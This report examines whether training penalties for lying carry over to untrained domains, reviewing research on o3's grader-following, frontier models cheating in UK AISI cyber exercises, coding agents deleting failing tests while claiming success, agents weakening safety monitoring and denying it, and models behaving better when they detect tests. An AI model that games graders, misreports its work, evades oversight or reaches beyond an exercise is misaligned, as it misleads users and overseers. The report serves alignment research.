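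No published study appears to have varied coverage and weight together while measuring lies on uncovered tasks. Cundy and Gleave varied the detection rate and β, and Wong and colleagues varied the weight and the detector's sensitivity, but both studies applied the checks throughout the training tasks. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training on mathematics problems with fixed penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 for wrong answers, and another version in which the penalty varies from prompt to prompt. The second version resembles a mixture of covered and uncovered prompts, since some carry no penalty. But the penalties apply to errors rather than lies, and a model can avoid an error by declining to answer.

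The existing sweeps can still help identify settings that are unlikely to carry over. If a detector and a penalty weight don't make a model honest about refunds, there is little reason to expect them to make it honest about insurance. Of the settings tested, strong KL regularization is the most promising for a domain that is in training but not penalized, because it doesn't require anyone to recognize a lie. This doesn't extend to domains absent from training.

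The sweeps can't provide a spillover ratio, because none of them measured lying on a task outside the penalty. They also can't show how much weight would replace a given amount of coverage. A model with a single tendency to lie and a model that treats each topic separately respond to a heavier penalty in the same way at full coverage, and differ only when some prompts carry no penalty.

A direct test could remove the penalty from half the training prompts, chosen at random from both refunds and insurance in one set of runs and taken only from insurance in the other. Coverage would be 50% in both sets, and researchers could repeat the comparison at several penalty weights. If the agent became honest everywhere in the random runs but kept lying about insurance in the others at every weight, the cause of that lying would be its ability to tell the topics apart. If a heavy enough penalty made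 it honest about insurance in both sets, a heavier penalty could substitute for wider coverage. Researchers would also need a third set of runs, with no insurance prompts in training, to learn whether honesty carries over to a domain where lying was never rewarded.

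## What frontier models show

Some models behave honestly when they believe their grader rewards honesty, and dishonestly when they believe it rewards something else. The grader is whatever scores a model's answers, such as a program that runs tests or a second model that judges the result. If the company's agent had learned honesty this way, it would tell patients the truth only when it thought someone was grading its honesty about insurance.

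*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this kind of reward-seeking. Scores on covered tasks can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from an honest one, so the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed too.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

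The simplest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt, and this sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, describes asking a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But models often recognize such a prompt as a test. One reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. This reasoning would make a reward-seeking model look like one that puts users first.

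The researchers instead changed the belief through fine-tuning. They had a language model write thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the target claim was true, then trained the model under study on them. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how an AI responded, because the model might simply have copied any behavior it read about.

Teaching one belief alone gave ambiguous results. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model that adopts a style its grader likes may likewise have concluded that users want it too. So the researchers made two copies of each model and taught both that the grader and another party, such as the developer, wanted opposite things. The copies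 differed in which side each party took. For some behaviour f, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite,

with the other party always opposing the grader. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers began with coding style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested four checkpoints (saved copies) from one o3 training run. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and EU law, the gap changed comparatively little. The grader gap grew clearly in two of the four tests the researchers relied on most, but the results were mixed in the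 other two.

They then taught the early and late checkpoints opposite facts about honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the main test, a supervisor makes the model promise never to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

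| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise were about twice as high when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, and the late checkpoint's were nearly 70 times as high. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any lie as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

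The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. After reading either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than it originally had. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both sets contained so much about honesty.

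### What this implies for a penalty

No honesty penalty was involved, so the study doesn't measure spillover. It does suggest one way that spillover could depend on a model's beliefs. Suppose the customer-service agent behaves like the late checkpoint, lying 87% of the time when it thinks the grader rewards only savings and 9% when it thinks the grader rewards honesty. The refund penalty convinces it that honesty counts in every refund conversation. It also assumes this in a share p of insurance conversations. If the control run lies 87% of the time in both domains, then

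spillover ratio = (87 − [9p + 87(1 − p)]) ÷ (87 − 9) = 78p ÷ 78 = p.

A heavier penalty on refunds would not change this ratio once the agent was convinced, unless it also changed what the agent believed about insurance. If insurance is an unpenalized domain, lies about it keep earning reward and the agent can learn that nobody grades honesty there, so p should fall toward zero. If insurance is an unseen domain, p depends on the agent's guess, which might depend on details such as whether the conversation resembles those in training. The company could raise p by making its checks hard to predict, but this kind of honesty would disappear if the agent learned that the checks had stopped.

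Højmark and colleagues argue that training a reward-seeking model against bad behavior may only change its beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings. Anti-scheming training offers some early support for this, since they note that it carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

Researchers could use this method to test an honesty penalty directly. They could penalize the agent for dishonest answers about refunds, then teach one copy that graders check its answers about insurance and another that they don't. If both copies were much more honest about insurance than a control trained without the penalty, the spillover would not depend on the agent believing it is graded. If only the copy that expected checks was more honest, the penalty would have taught the agent to be honest where it expects a check.

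The main limit of the existing evidence is that the trend comes from a single training run. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents might also change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models before and after fine-tuning. Later checkpoints could in principle show a larger gap because they absorb documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations for the coding-style results and found none adequate.

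### Do other models follow the grader?

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three harder tests, it failed for the copy trained to please users, which sided slightly more with the grader than with users. The original GPT-OSS-120B already leaned toward the grader, so the training to please users may not have been strong enough.

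They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The test covered only coding style, so it doesn't show whether these models' honesty also followed the grader.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders. That seems to conflict with the earlier finding that reward hackers built on the same two models learned specific ways to cheat and hardly misbehaved elsewhere. Both could be true, since a model may tend to satisfy graders on any task without becoming harmful in conversation.

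The evidence from Anthropic's models concerns whether they are aware of graders, not whether they obey them. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between environments that were easier to exploit and those that were harder, and the difference grew over training.

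*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project from December 2026, applied the method used on o3 to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The o3 result did not replicate. Vigji takes this as good news about Olmo's alignment, which may be right, since different training runs could easily produce different amounts of reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only reflect a poor setup. The o3 finding remains the stronger evidence about o3, and there is little basis for assuming that every model trained with reinforcement learning behaves the same way.

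Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that depends on whether a model is being observed, if the model has already been given traits that favour such behaviour.

### GPT-5 and impossible tasks

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, but OpenAI rewarded GPT-5, released in August 2025, for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks. OpenAI then compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3.

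| Where OpenAI looked for deception | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an impossible obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about an image missing from the prompt | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The first two tests closely resemble the training, so they mostly show that it worked where OpenAI applied it. The last row is better evidence of carryover, because ChatGPT users ask about far more than broken code and missing images, and deception still fell by more than half. The drop is small in percentage points, but o3's rate was only 4.8% to begin with, so the proportional fall is the fairer comparison.

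This could be spillover, but ordinary conversations also include failed tools and attachments that never arrived. If much of o3's deception in real traffic involved such cases, the training covered it directly. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many other ways, and a more capable model has fewer failures to conceal. OpenAI would have needed to test a version of GPT-5 without the honesty training to separate these explanations.

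Coverage may still have mattered in later models. If OpenAI kept this training for GPT-5.1 Thinking, the training did not stop the model from using a calculator trick to avoid citations, a situation unlike the impossible tasks.

### Cheating, and false reports about it

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which examines whether frontier models cheat, meaning that they take a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow. It covers cybersecurity exercises in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all of them tried to at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for the solution or attacked a system outside the exercise. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the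 rates, based on 475 runs for each model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom rows probably isn't. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of each model's training, including alignment training, substantially affect the rate.

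Rankings also depend on the test. In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same test setup. In AISI's exercises, that model ranked in the middle of the three OpenAI models.

Cheating is not itself lying, but AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. AISI notes that this could be a sincere misunderstanding, in which case an honesty penalty shouldn't apply. OpenAI's confession training targets the same failure to report misconduct, but the AISI results don't show which of these models, if any, received it.

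A configuration error made one AISI exercise impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's testing systems. The case would be revealing if the model had received training like GPT-5's, but AISI did not name the model.

Records of real use show behavior closer to lying. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organization Transluce examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and its own work. About 2% of the sessions, roughly 170, contained severe misrepresentation of success. In one case, an agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new system deleted a failing test and reported that it had converted the tests. It had noted the deletion in its reasoning, which makes an honest mistake unlikely.

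OpenAI has also published cases of its own agents misbehaving. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that there were 19 by mid-month, most of them from May or June. Later in October, ABC News reported on two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. Such cases show that serious dishonesty still occurs in frontier models, but not how often, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and did not compare them with the number of times its agents behaved well.

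### Newer models cheat less

By the end of 2026, cheating seemed to be falling. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) cites a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

An earlier test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found a similar drop in cheating, but no similar improvement in honesty. On a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, the model cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that some runs the graders had marked as cheating looked at first like false alarms, because the model's description of its solution sounded legitimate. The description gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, which hid what the code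 was doing. The model seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. These results are very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work. If they are right, whatever reduced the cheating did little to make the model more honest about cheating when it did cheat.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also improved unevenly. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could evidently report obstacles when told to.

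GPT-5's training covered similar missing inputs. OpenAI may have changed that training since, or it may have stopped generalizing to longer tasks. Or the training may discourage false claims of success without encouraging a model to volunteer bad news. An agent that does not tell a patient that a claim form is missing has not lied under Ren and colleagues' definition, and a penalty on false statements would not cover its silence.

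### Why released models are weak evidence on spillover

An outsider can't calculate a spillover ratio for a released model without knowing which lies its developer penalized, and developers rarely disclose this. GPT-5's system card gives more detail than most. It names some of the situations in which OpenAI trained for honesty, but it doesn't list everything else that earned or lost reward. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a fall in lying came from a covered domain, an unpenalized one or an unseen one, and the answer would affect where a company decides to build checks.

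A new model also differs from the previous one in its data, size, reward functions and safety training, often all at once. When lying falls between two releases, the cause might be a penalty, a better persona from earlier training or fewer tasks that encourage lying. Even if lying persists, a penalty might have reduced it from a higher level. Jagadeesh and colleagues included a control run for their trait rewards, so their smaller experiment is better evidence about carry-over than any comparison of GPT-5 with o3.

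Models may also recognize when they are being tested. The Fable 5.2 study measured how much this can matter by taking a task that offered a shortcut and adding one line at the start to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model appears to have improved by 46 points with the line, but by 23 points without it. A developer who used only labelled tests would therefore have seen twice the improvement that appeared in the unlabelled task. This result comes from one artificial environment, but the problem is not limited to Anthropic. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, which cites work by the interpretability company Goodfire and AISI, models that say they are in a test appear safer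 than they are. Such remarks roughly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

The company might therefore get truthful answers to invented insurance questions and record a high spillover ratio, even if real patients were still told false deadlines.

Records of real conversations reduce this problem because the agent has less reason to think it is being tested. Transluce's sessions have this advantage but lack a control model and an account of what the developers penalized. A developer could supply both by training two versions of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and comparing how often they lie in real conversations on subjects the penalty didn't cover. It would have to establish the truth in at least a sample of those conversations, which requires the same records and expert reviewers that were missing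 when the penalty was designed to leave those subjects out. However, a few hundred checked conversations might be enough to measure the difference, while training would need many thousands.
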